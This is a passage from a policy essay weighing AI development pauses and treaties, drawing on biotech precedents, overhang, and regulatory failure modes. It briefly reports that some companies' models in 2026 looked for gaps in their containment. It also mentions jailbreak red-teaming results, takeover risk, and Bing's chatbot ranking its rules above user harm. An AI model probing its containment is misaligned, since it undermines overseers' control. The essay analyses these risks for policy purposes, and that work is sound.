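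Countries that joined a treaty would have some leverage over those that refused, because the supply of advanced chips depends on a few countries. In November, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The American broadcaster VOA reports that they promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. The declaration doesn't limit anyone's AI development, but treaty members could cooperate in a similar way to keep chips from states that refused to join. However, China would have to be part of the treaty, and its foreign ministry responded to the declaration by opposing "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI.

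Getting states to sign is also easier than getting them to comply. The Paris Agreement on climate change has 194 parties. Each had until February 2025 to submit a new plan for cutting emissions, but Finke notes that only 57 had done so by September.

### Who decides that development is safe?

A treaty also has to specify when its limits will end. Finke examined the exit terms of treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None of these treaties defines what would count as achieving its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover how a country can leave early.

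Finke, whose paper appeared at a workshop in July 2026, recommends that an agreement limiting training compute last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, subject to the parties' approval. The conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, catastrophic effects on society, and AI that escapes human control. If the parties could not agree on them within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. In the earlier worked example, five extra years would raise the chance that alignment succeeds from 24% to 45%, and seven would raise it to 50%, provided that research kept its present pace and no overhang shortened the time available afterwards.

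A condition for lifting the limit is hard to make both accurate and easy to check. A fixed date is easy to check, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend the last year preparing to restart. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might not accept its judgement, especially if they worried more about unemployment than about extinction. Counting accidents is unreliable because a good record with limited systems is weak evidence about the safety of more powerful ones, and somebody who wanted the limit to stay could cause an accident on purpose.

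A technical test can give a misleadingly good result, even though it sounds more objective. In an example Finke describes, paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output in ten test cases, and none succeeded in all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A treaty that made the first result its condition for relaxing the limit would have relaxed it too soon.

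Finke would let experts propose the conditions and governments decide. This seems sensible, but if an extension needs everyone's agreement, the government least worried about AI can end the limit by refusing. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen group of parties might be enough, though it is hard to imagine the United States or China joining a treaty that leaves it out of that group. MIRI's treaty avoids the problem by lasting until people can build superintelligence safely, but fewer governments may sign a treaty with no end date.

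A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, a period Finke bases on how quickly an outsider could build a data centre. In Gan's model, if the leader had to wait four months after discovering a breach before restarting, the agreement could hold only until about month 4, instead of month 18.9. A treaty could avoid this by letting a country suspend its obligations as soon as inspectors confirm a breach, and requiring notice only for other withdrawals.

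Countries have used such clauses in ways that others disliked. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and rogue states. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other members still don't recognise its departure. Finke would omit the clause if no state outside the agreement could realistically build frontier AI.

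### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The United States and China have announced nothing close to such a treaty. Their leaders met in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen on 19 November.

| Subject | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Talks on the risks and benefits of AI | Both governments agreed in writing |
| A channel for reporting AI incidents | Both governments agreed in writing, but it was not working by mid-November |
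| Sharing methods for testing models before release | Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected it |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed |
| "Joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" | Trump said that he and Xi wanted them |
| A limit on training | Neither government has announced one |

The two written commitments date from September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "SI" and the Chinese one to "AI". It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). According to VOA, officials were still relying mostly on direct contact with one another in mid-November.

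Sharing test methods would be more useful for a future treaty than anything else officials have discussed but not yet done. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the US and China to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models. Inspectors from both countries would need a common way to measure how capable a model is, and the countries can develop one without slowing down their AI work.

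The military understanding is vague. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site volny.centrum.cz, raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. It also notes that China's account of the meeting mentions keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on weapons. The principle isn't new, since Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that people must control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

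Trump's remarks on regulation are mixed. Frudd reports that he favoured "reasonable" rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". According to VOA, he has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", which would be hard to reconcile with a compute limit that both countries enforced.

The incident channel could still become useful under a later treaty. If inspectors found something suspicious, their government could use the channel to ask about it before restarting its own programme, which might keep a mistake from ending the agreement. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, with their dispute over chips unresolved.

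## What happened when governments restricted other research?

No government has yet stopped frontier AI research, so the best evidence on how such a restriction would work comes from other fields. Over the past fifty years, scientists and governments have restricted several kinds of biological research, with mixed results.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and have bacteria copy the resulting recombinant DNA. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying the wrong genes might spread cancer. In April 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to stop the most worrying experiments. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these involved animal tumour viruses or made bacteria more toxic or resistant to drugs. A biologist could easily tell whether a planned experiment was on that list.

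The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* records that the committee also called a conference and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a group to write safety guidelines. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* describes the moratorium as voluntary and widely accepted, even though nobody could punish violators. In February 1975, 134 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with a few lawyers and 18 reporters. The scientists agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them.

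The NIH turned these principles into guidelines in 1976. Institutions must follow them to receive NIH funding (NIH, 2026). The agency first proposed replacing them nearly 50 years later, in its *Request for Comment* (2026). Congress considered extending the guidelines to private companies in the late 1970s but never did, though most companies followed them anyway.

The restrictions helped safety research. The guidelines allowed some experiments only in specially weakened bacteria, which did not exist when the conference met, so anyone who wanted to do those experiments had a reason to want the safety work to succeed. A team at the University of Alabama in Birmingham had a suitable strain ready in 1976. The early fears proved exaggerated, and the NIH relaxed its rules within a few years.

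The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were similar in that the people doing the work stopped the riskiest parts and resumed with better containment. But some of the companies' models had looked for gaps in their containment, which bacteria do not do. Money was also less of an obstacle in 1975. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* notes that the new techniques had no practical application yet, although it expected some. Genentech, the first company founded to exploit them, opened a year later, after scientists had agreed on the principles. AI companies are already selling the technology that a ban would restrict.

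### Making viruses more dangerous

The U.S. Government (2014) applied the term "gain-of-function research" to any modification that gives a biological agent new or enhanced activity. The controversy concerns the small part of this work that could make a dangerous microbe worse. In 2012, two groups made headlines by enabling the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets. Akst reports in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* that this prompted a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research.

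On 17 October 2014, the U.S. government paused new funding for experiments that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the respiratory route (U.S. Government, 2014). It asked researchers who already had grants or used other money to stop such work voluntarily. The head of a funding agency could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

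Even official descriptions of the pause differed. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* says it covered projects intended to strengthen a virus, but the policy covered projects that could reasonably be expected to do so. A team adapting MERS to mice to test a vaccine, for example, might make the virus more dangerous without intending to. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that many researchers were unsure how to proceed. Francis Collins, then the NIH's director, later said that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that the agency had exempted ten of them.

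Officials planned to spend six months on expert advice and three on writing a new policy, but the pause lasted 38 months, until case-by-case review replaced it in December 2017. The government spent much of that time assessing risks and consulting committees, which was useful but different from inventing safer experiments.

A stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The new version is dated 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order.

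The White House's 2025 order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, defines dangerous gain-of-function research as research that seeks or achieves at least one of seven outcomes and could have significant consequences for society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, changing which species it can infect, and recreating an extinct agent.

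The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) widens the definition to research with a "substantial risk" of such an outcome, and forbids federal funding for it. Research that "could potentially" lead to one needs an independent board's review before it can receive federal money. Scientists must classify their own proposals, and the board may audit up to 25% of those declared harmless each year. A scientist who wrongly declared three proposals harmless would face at most a 58% chance of an audit. Violators can lose their federal grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

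NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents this as the first explicit prohibition on such research. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the review of borderline cases, because no list could anticipate every experiment. But even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control, thinks the results could "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The immunologist Gigi Gronvall believes the policy is meant to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research. (Both comments appear in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.)

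Their worry has some basis. Agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025, and about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. These projects are to stay suspended until agencies implement the new policy, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. The agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their guidance.

The ban does not cover privately funded research. According to the first footnote of the 2026 policy, stopping this research at every American institution would take a new statute. Congress would also have to act to give oversight to a public body independent of the funding departments (Reason, 2025). The exclusion of private money seriously limits gain-of-function policy as a model for AI. Most virologists depend on public grants, but the leading AI companies do not, so a funding ban would barely affect them.

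### Stem cells and the escape from a funding limit

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human ones in 1998, using a method that destroyed embryos. In August 2001, President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on existing cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory), but not on new ones. Scientists could still use private or state money to study new lines, as long as they kept that work separate from federally funded research.

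In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Furman, Murray and Stern estimated how much the policy slowed American research. They started from 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells and treated every later paper that cited one of them as follow-on research. They compared how many follow-on papers came from the United States and from other countries, before and after the policy.

America's share might have fallen anyway as other countries invested more in science. The study therefore made the same comparison for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. That field also began with an American breakthrough in 1998 and seemed equally promising, but the policy did not affect it.

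Suppose, with invented numbers, that American and foreign scientists each publish 100 follow-on papers a year in both fields. Some years later, foreign output has doubled to 200 in both, and so has American output on RNA interference. If American stem-cell output has reached only 120, the shortfall is

1 − (120 / 200) / (200 / 200) = 40%.

The real calculation also allows for the age of each original paper and for how often scientists cite it.

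| Period | Shortfall in American follow-on research |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% |
| 2002–2003 | 59% |
| 2004–2007 | 29% |

By 2007 the shortfall was no longer statistically detectable. The 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while other institutions recovered only in part. Harvard, for instance, opened a stem-cell institute in 2004 that had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. Researchers also got around the limit by working with foreign partners. Papers with both American and foreign authors fell behind in 2001 but not afterwards.

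*Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, in The Scientist, argues that the limits increased total funding by prompting states, companies and philanthropists to contribute. Private money did help, but state money came too late to start the recovery. New Jersey was the first state to pay for research projects, in December 2005.

The policy can't explain the whole decline. It came in August 2001, and a project takes six months to a year to produce a paper, so most of the papers published that year came from projects that began before the announcement. Furman and colleagues suspect that uncertainty after the 2000 election also discouraged research, but they can't separate the two effects. The measured decline also depends on which research is used for comparison. Human embryonic work fell significantly behind other stem-cell research only in 2002 and 2003, but that comparison is less reliable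 because scientists could easily move between the two fields.

The fall was still large for a policy that made nothing illegal and provided the first federal grants for this research. If capability research everywhere slowed by 59% for two years and by 29% after that, 3 years' worth of work would take about 5.1 years. In the earlier worked example, that would raise the chance that alignment succeeds from 24% to 35%. However, the study measured how far American scientists fell behind foreign ones, and found no sign that research elsewhere declined. A national limit on AI might likewise change where the work happens more than how much gets done. Frontier AI companies are also much more like Harvard than like a university that depends on federal grants.

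The main objection to embryonic stem cell research weakened somewhat in 2006 and 2007, when scientists found ways to turn ordinary adult cells into cells much like embryonic ones without using embryos. A Japanese team did so first, so little of this advance can be credited to the American limits.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. Its members promise not to develop, produce or stockpile microbes and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. They may keep dangerous microbes to make vaccines, so whether an activity is legal depends largely on its purpose. The treaty created no inspection agency. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

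The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and then destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this explanation plausible.

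Western governments learned how large the programme was only when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Scher ranks whistleblowers first among ways of finding covert AI projects, and Pasechnik's defection supports that ranking. But a 14-year delay would be far too long for a treaty meant to control AI.

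The Biological Weapons Convention had some value. It gave the many countries with little interest in biological weapons a way to commit to not building them, and no government now openly claims a right to build them. Negotiators later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch determined cheats and would expose the secrets of its biodefence programme and its companies. AI inspections would probably meet the same objection.

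Like biological weapons, frontier AI may have military value, and forbidden work on it is hard to tell from legitimate work. Equipment that grows anthrax can also make vaccines, and a data centre that runs models for customers can also train new ones. Large training runs would be easier to find than the Soviet laboratories were, but research on better algorithms would be just as easy to hide as those laboratories.

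### Why nobody has cloned a person

Reproductive cloning means creating a child with nearly the same genes as an existing person. It became a practical question in February 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. She was their only success in 277 attempts. Within weeks, President Bill Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning and asked private laboratories not to attempt it either. Dozens of countries have since banned reproductive cloning. A nonbinding United Nations declaration from 2005 also opposes human cloning.

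A 2001 British law made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation, with a penalty of up to ten years in prison. The law banned one physical act, so a doctor could easily tell what was forbidden. Scientists could still clone embryos for research under licence.

There is still no credible evidence that anybody has cloned a child. A company linked to the Raëlian religious movement claimed to have done so in 2002 but never produced proof.

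Legal bans may only partly explain why there are no known cloned children. The United States has no federal law against reproductive cloning, and no cases are known there either. People have little to gain from cloning a person, because cloning animals often fails or produces unhealthy offspring, most people find the idea of human cloning repellent, and those who want children usually have better options.

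Meanwhile, scientists have continued research close to human reproductive cloning. They obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, and a Chinese team announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method in 2018. That same year, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited the genes of embryos that became twin girls. Chinese guidelines forbade this, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. His case suggests that a taboo like the one on cloning people can fail once a technique is easy enough for one determined person with a small team.

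A ban on superintelligence that allowed less capable AI would resemble Britain's cloning law in forbidding an end product while permitting much of the research near it. But courts have no test for superintelligence comparable to the DNA test that can settle whether a child is a clone.

### How frontier AI compares

| Research | What people could gain by continuing | Who could do it | What outsiders could see |
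|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Scientific credit, with products still years away | A small group of specialist laboratories | Grant proposals and papers |
| Gain-of-function | Papers and possibly better vaccines | Specialist virology laboratories | Grant proposals and papers, but little private work |
| Embryonic stem cells | Scientific credit and possible treatments | Universities and companies in several countries | Papers and sources of funding |
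| Biological weapons | Military advantage | States with advanced microbiology | Very little |
| Reproductive cloning | Little money, some notoriety | Specialists in many countries | A living child |
| Frontier AI | Enormous profits and military advantage | A few companies for the largest training runs, many more people for algorithms | Large data centres, but little research on algorithms |

Compliance was best where breaking the rule offered little reward. This makes compliance with an AI ban less likely, because frontier AI has both commercial and military value. None of the five restrictions required an industry to give up an established, profitable product. However, only a small number of companies can afford the largest training runs, so a regulator could watch them far more closely than the NIH could watch every biology laboratory.

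A ban on AI might also have to work better than any of these restrictions did. If someone cloned a child, that child might suffer, but the cloning ban could stay in force and do nearly as much good as before. But one secret project that built a misaligned superintelligence could make everyone else's compliance useless. The cloning ban is therefore a weaker precedent than it seems, unless an AI ban only has to delay the first violation.

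The recombinant DNA rules are the best example of researchers using the time during restrictions to make their work safer. This worked partly because scientists knew they needed bacteria that would die outside the laboratory and could test whether they had them. Alignment researchers have no equivalent test for superintelligence. A law could still create the same incentive by promising to permit a class of experiments once somebody demonstrates an adequate safeguard. Companies that wanted to resume would then have a reason to pay for safety work, but also to exaggerate its success.

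American presidents changed several of these policies without Congress. Barack Obama lifted the stem-cell limits in 2009. The day before the gain-of-function policy was due to take effect, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. An AI ban based on an executive order might last only one presidential term. In the worked example, four extra years would raise the chance of success from 24% to 42%, provided that companies did not spend those years preparing to catch up once the next president took office.

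## Could regulation make alignment less likely?

An American ban that lasted only one four-year presidency could make alignment less likely to succeed. Chips would keep improving during the ban, and researchers would keep finding better methods. The first company to resume training could then build something far more capable than the last model trained before the ban, and alignment researchers would have had no chance to study models of intermediate capability.

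### When the ban ends

Belrose thinks sudden jumps of this kind account for almost all the catastrophic risk from misalignment. When progress is gradual, each new system is only modestly more powerful than the last, so developers can use well-tested models to help align it. After a jump caused by a compute overhang, the new system may be far more powerful than any model they trust.

She calculates the size of the overhang from the price of hardware. Computing power per dollar doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021, and at that rate AI systems would be 16 times faster after a ten-year pause. A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a forum essay that plays down the danger, estimates a factor of about 32,000 after only three years. He multiplies a 64-fold gain from better chips by a 64-fold gain from better algorithms and an 8-fold rise in spending.

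His figure for chips is based on computing power per dollar quadrupling every year, which is much faster than Belrose's rate. The other rows below are based on her rate and on methods improving threefold a year, or 1.4-fold if a research ban works moderately well.

| What happens during a three-year pause | Chips | Methods | Spending | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The commenter's figures | 64 | 64 | 8 | 32,768 |
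| The law limits only large training runs | 2.3 | 27 | 8 | About 500 |
| The law also restricts research | 2.3 | 2.8 | 8 | About 50 |
| The law also stops new chips | 1 | 2.8 | 1 | About 3 |

Most of this growth would have happened anyway, but over three years instead of all at once. Judging by the table, overhang is mainly a problem for laws that limit only training. Those are also the easiest laws to pass, because chips have so many other uses. Another commenter on the same essay thinks a limit on the largest training runs is the only realistic pause, and that it would leave about 90% of the problem unsolved.

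Limiting chips may also slow the development of new methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and finds that halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of that length. In its illustrative scenario, systems that can do a month's work with 50% reliability arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The model assumes that researchers need computing power for experiments to develop new methods. Barnett's catalogue of inventions that required little computing power counts against this assumption, since researchers could keep making many such inventions with very few chips.

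AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that a stock of chips and ideas leads to a jump in capabilities only if two things happen: the limit ends suddenly or somebody evades it, and developers can return to where they would have been without the limit. The second is uncertain because developers learn from each training run. A company will be better at training a model with 10²⁸ FLOP if it trained one with 10²⁷ the year before.

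*Against “argument from overhang risk”* adds that a pause would reduce investment in chips, research and supporting tools, and that fewer people would enter the field. The commenters reply that people would still buy chips to play video games and run existing models. This is a problem for supporters of a ban who promise that everyone can keep their chatbots, because running those chatbots would help sustain chip production.

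There are few historical examples of such a jump. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause with an outside cause followed by rapid catch-up. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of World War II, during which engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. The record rose little until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke it. Two years of very fast progress followed, though the record didn't quite return to its old trend.

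One explanation for the lack of examples is that governments rarely lift a ban completely. Another is that investors and talented people lose interest in a banned technology. The second explanation was more persuasive in 2023, when AI depended more on promises, than it is now that AI companies have so many paying customers. Outside events also rarely stop a technology while its main input keeps improving, so a few hundred graphs may contain very few real tests.

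Overhang, the tendency of developers to catch up quickly once a ban ends, is a better argument against a short ban than a long one. Even if developers returned fully to the old trend, a long enough ban would still delay a dangerous system. Suppose the system is 3 years away and developers catch up as soon as a ban ends. After a two-year ban, it still arrives in year 3, so alignment researchers have lost two years of access to newer models and gained no extra time. After a ten-year ban, it arrives in year 10. Even if alignment research ran at a third of its present pace during those ten years, researchers would do slightly more work than in 3 years without a ban.

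Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, even finds a case in which catching up quickly makes a pause safer. The model has two sources of danger. One grows with every month that people use a system of a given capability, and the other with every increase in capability, however fast it happens. A 12-month pause at the start adds little danger of the first kind, because the system in use is still fairly weak. The developer then resumes with more chips and spends less time at the dangerous levels. If *H* is the total danger over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is

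1 − e^(−*H*).

The wait adds 0.028 to *H*, but the faster progress afterwards removes 0.201, so the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%, even if safety research achieves nothing. A pause that starts after month 12.8 of what would have been an 18-month climb raises the risk instead.

This result assumes that a given increase in capability is equally dangerous whether it takes a year or a week, which Belrose denies. Gan acknowledges that faster catching up could add risk if the assumption is wrong. The effect is also small compared with the effect of using the pause well. When the freed computing power goes to safety research, a pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 21 to 68 percentage points, depending on how safety research works. All these numbers come from an illustrative scenario.

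A legislature could reduce the jump by lifting the limit gradually. Developers making up three missed years of progress would move at twice the old pace if they did it in three years, but only a third faster if they took nine. Belrose doubts that politicians would keep to a careful schedule, especially if developers in other countries were catching up.

A ban could also end with more developers close to the lead than it began with. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the philosopher's views, warns that a moratorium could leave many developers just below the limit, ready to race when it lifts. Greenblatt estimates that the risk of takeover is much lower when the leading company can use a lead of several months to work on safety. If everyone reached the limit during a ban, no company would have that lead. Accumulating chips would also shorten leads between countries, as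 it does in Gan's model of a joint pause. In that model, leads shrink by about as much if full-speed development takes twice as long.

The best evidence would come from a leading developer that skipped a generation of models and then tried to train the next one. If its models returned to the old trend within months, legislators should worry about overhang. The companies' pauses in 2026 lasted only weeks, too short to show whether this would happen.

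### Who would keep working

If a ban stops mainly the careful developers, the others take the lead. Belrose expects illegal laboratories to appear inside countries that pause, using chips abroad to avoid inspectors. The researchers least worried about safety could take jobs with foreign companies without leaving home. (Rival governments might also use the opportunity to get ahead.)

In one of the very short stories in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, by the blogger 1a3orn, a hit film about an AI that kills everyone frightens the United States into shutting down its leading laboratories. Some researchers move to India and Australia. Between one and four years later, AI is as capable as it was going to be anyway, but the people building it are in countries that care less about safety. Most of the safety work done by Americans in the meantime is useless because the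 systems they worked on were too weak. 1a3orn doesn't think this exact story is likely, but expects something like several of the stories to happen if governments regulate AI heavily.

The earlier worked example shows how long a ban would have to delay AI to make up for less careful developers. Suppose careful developers always use what alignment researchers know, and careless ones use it half the time. With three years left, the careful developers have a 24% chance of success. For the careless ones to have the same chance, researchers would need a 48% chance of finishing in time, which takes nine years. The ban therefore helps only if the careless developers need more than nine years to do what the careful ones would have done in three.

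Nine years seems possible for an illegal group that has to hide its chips, but not for a large company a few months behind the leaders. Restricting that company's hardware may not be enough to hold it back. Barnett expects American export controls to have little effect on how fast rival states improve their algorithms. So the selection argument is strong against a law that doesn't cover a serious competitor, but fairly weak if only criminals escape the law.

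To settle the question, researchers would need to know how quickly the remaining developers progress without new frontier models to copy. It would also help to know whether developers who ignore a law are more careless. This seems likely, but a foreign company might ignore an American ban simply because it doesn't apply there.

### Rules aimed at the wrong danger

In another of 1a3orn's stories, an employee called Alice suspects that her company's new model has dangerous capabilities that nobody has explored. Congress passed the regulations before anyone had invented the method that worries her. Her manager tells her to stop investigating and work only on getting the model approved. The regulator won't approve it because it is slightly worse than the last one at recognising people with facial tattoos or partly shaved heads.

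A rule aimed at a minor problem can make alignment less likely if complying with it takes safety researchers' time away from a major one. This does not always happen, because a company could hire other people to handle the minor problem. A regulator could check for this by recording how safety staff spend their time before and after a rule takes effect. If the law adds compliance officers without taking up researchers' time, it wastes money but does little harm to alignment.

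Lawmakers could easily choose the wrong target, since experts disagree so much about what AI safety requires. For example, a law might require models to resist jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. But Belrose argues that too much training to resist jailbreaks can make a model treat people as adversaries. Her evidence is a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that its rules mattered more than not harming that user. One conversation can't show what caused the behaviour, but it is a good reason to research jailbreak resistance further before mandating it.

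*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that attempts to regulate poorly understood risks often fail or backfire, and that governments find it difficult and costly to change course afterwards. It gives the example of the Audio Home Recording Act, which Congress passed in 1992 to deal with home taping. The personal computer made most of the law obsolete almost at once. An outdated rule on alignment could do more harm than one on home taping, because it could take up the best researchers' time during the years when their work matters most.

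Regulation could also burden small teams more than large organisations. 1a3orn imagines a group that can't get permission to use the computing power it needs for a harmless interpretability experiment, while the regulator keeps approving huge requests from leading AI laboratories and defence contractors because the forms suit them and officials have known them for years. If an application takes two people a year, a company with 1,000 employees loses 0.2% of its working time that year, while a team of eight loses 25%. Belrose expects officials to review safety research for its effect on capability, and compares the resulting delays to those in American medical research.

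An exemption for small experiments would solve much of this. MIRI's draft treaty, for instance, requires no approval for runs below 10²² FLOP. But an independent team that wanted to retrain a frontier model would still need permission, and a regulator could favour the companies that already had permission. Researchers could easily collect evidence on this if the law required the regulator to publish who made each application, how long it took and what the regulator decided.

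Supporters of a ban can also appeal to doubts about governments' competence. *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI* summarises the economist's case for competition and the rule of law over regulating in advance. A commenter agrees that governments would probably regulate AI badly, and therefore prefers an international pause, which requires less technical competence. This is a good argument for limiting training runs or chips, but not for banning capability research, because officials would have to decide what counts as capability research, which is a very technical question.

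### Power to enforce a ban

Belrose objects to a global pause partly because she thinks governments would fail to agree on one. She also thinks that if they did agree, the institutions needed to enforce it would greatly increase the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny, which she considers as bad as other existential catastrophes.

The danger grows as chips and algorithms improve, because inspectors have to watch ever smaller machines. A government that can search every computer and imprison people for publishing algorithms can use the same powers against its opponents. If every country belongs to the same system, dissidents have nowhere to go. Enforcement between countries could also be violent. Belrose quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. She fears that strong public support for a pause would tempt governments to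 go to war.

Regulation can also concentrate power in companies. In 1a3orn's last story, Congress requires a licence for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. This outlaws every useful open model, including those whose internals independent researchers studied. Three large companies get all the business and eventually make more than half of all goods manufactured in the United States. A ban that exempted the armed forces would create a similar problem by moving the most advanced work into the military, where outsiders could see very little of it.

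Governments already restrict nuclear material and chemical weapons without a world dictatorship, and inspecting large data centres is not obviously harder. The amount of surveillance needed depends on how small a machine they have to inspect. A law that covers only clusters of at least 10,000 chips affects a limited number of companies, most of them used to regulation. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, MIRI's limit of 16 chips would have to fall to the level of home computers in about four years. A government could therefore enforce a short ban, or one that slowed algorithmic progress, with much less surveillance than a long ban that did not slow it.

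Some opponents go further and argue that a world which gave up advanced AI for good would end in a police state or in ruin. The history of nuclear power suggests a less extreme outcome. Nuclear plants in the United States were getting cheaper to build in the 1960s, until tighter safety rules helped make them much more expensive, and the industry stagnated for decades. Winter and Bullock think that cheap nuclear power would probably have saved hundreds of thousands of people from early deaths caused by air pollution. Those deaths may be reason enough to regret the stagnation, but other industries kept improving, and nobody needed a police state to keep people from building reactors.

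The comparison with nuclear power is limited because nuclear regulation largely enforced itself by making reactors unprofitable, whereas illegal AI could be very profitable. AI can also be copied onto a disk, unlike a power station, and a few decades of nuclear stagnation are weak evidence of whether a ban could last for centuries. But a world without AI above a certain level would still have medicine, other engineering and ordinary economic growth, so opponents of a ban need to explain why those would fail.

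Doing nothing also risks concentrating power, because a company or government that controlled the first superintelligence might be able to dominate everyone else without any inspectors. The most relevant evidence is about how few chips a dangerous system needs, and whether inspectors can check on chips without reading everything that people do with them. If inspectors can do this, Belrose's objection applies mainly to very long bans. Otherwise, even a supporter of a ban should want it to end before inspectors have to watch people's homes.

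### Would voters regret it?

A ban could also fail by coming too early. Voters would notice its drawbacks. If no catastrophe happened, some would conclude the ban had worked, but others would decide the danger had never existed, and legislators might refuse to act later when the danger was clearer. A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* opposes stopping current training runs because he wants people who worry about AI to keep their credibility for later. The essay's author replies that credibility isn't his goal and that the loss would come only after the pause ended. This reply is weak if governments might need a second pause.

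The losses would also come early. Gan calculates what customers would lose if a developer spent 7.5 months using all its computing power for safety research and then resumed development with a larger share for safety than before. They would lose about 4% of the value of AI services over five years, but about half over the first two, because they would have no service for the first 7.5 months and then get a smaller share of the computing power and wait longer for improvements. In return, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 8%, but if a catastrophe were prevented, nobody would see it. Members of the House of Representatives face an election every two years, so many would have to defend the losses before the services recovered. Repeal would be even more tempting if patients in another country were getting better treatment from newer AI.

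AI Impacts argues that governments find it easier to pass regulations than to repeal them. The coalition that won the ban would still exist when it came up for renewal, and the industry that opposed it would probably have less money. Belrose thinks the decision to lift a pause would become part of the culture war and have little to do with the state of safety research. This could make a ban end too soon or last too long.

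These dangers can't all happen together, and 1a3orn says that some of the stories are mutually exclusive by design. A ban that voters repeal after two years won't become a permanent tyranny, while a ban that never ends causes an overhang only if somebody evades it. Listing every possible failure as if all of them would happen therefore makes regulation look worse than it is. But supporters who promise a permanent ban to calm fears of an overhang make the fear of tyranny more reasonable.

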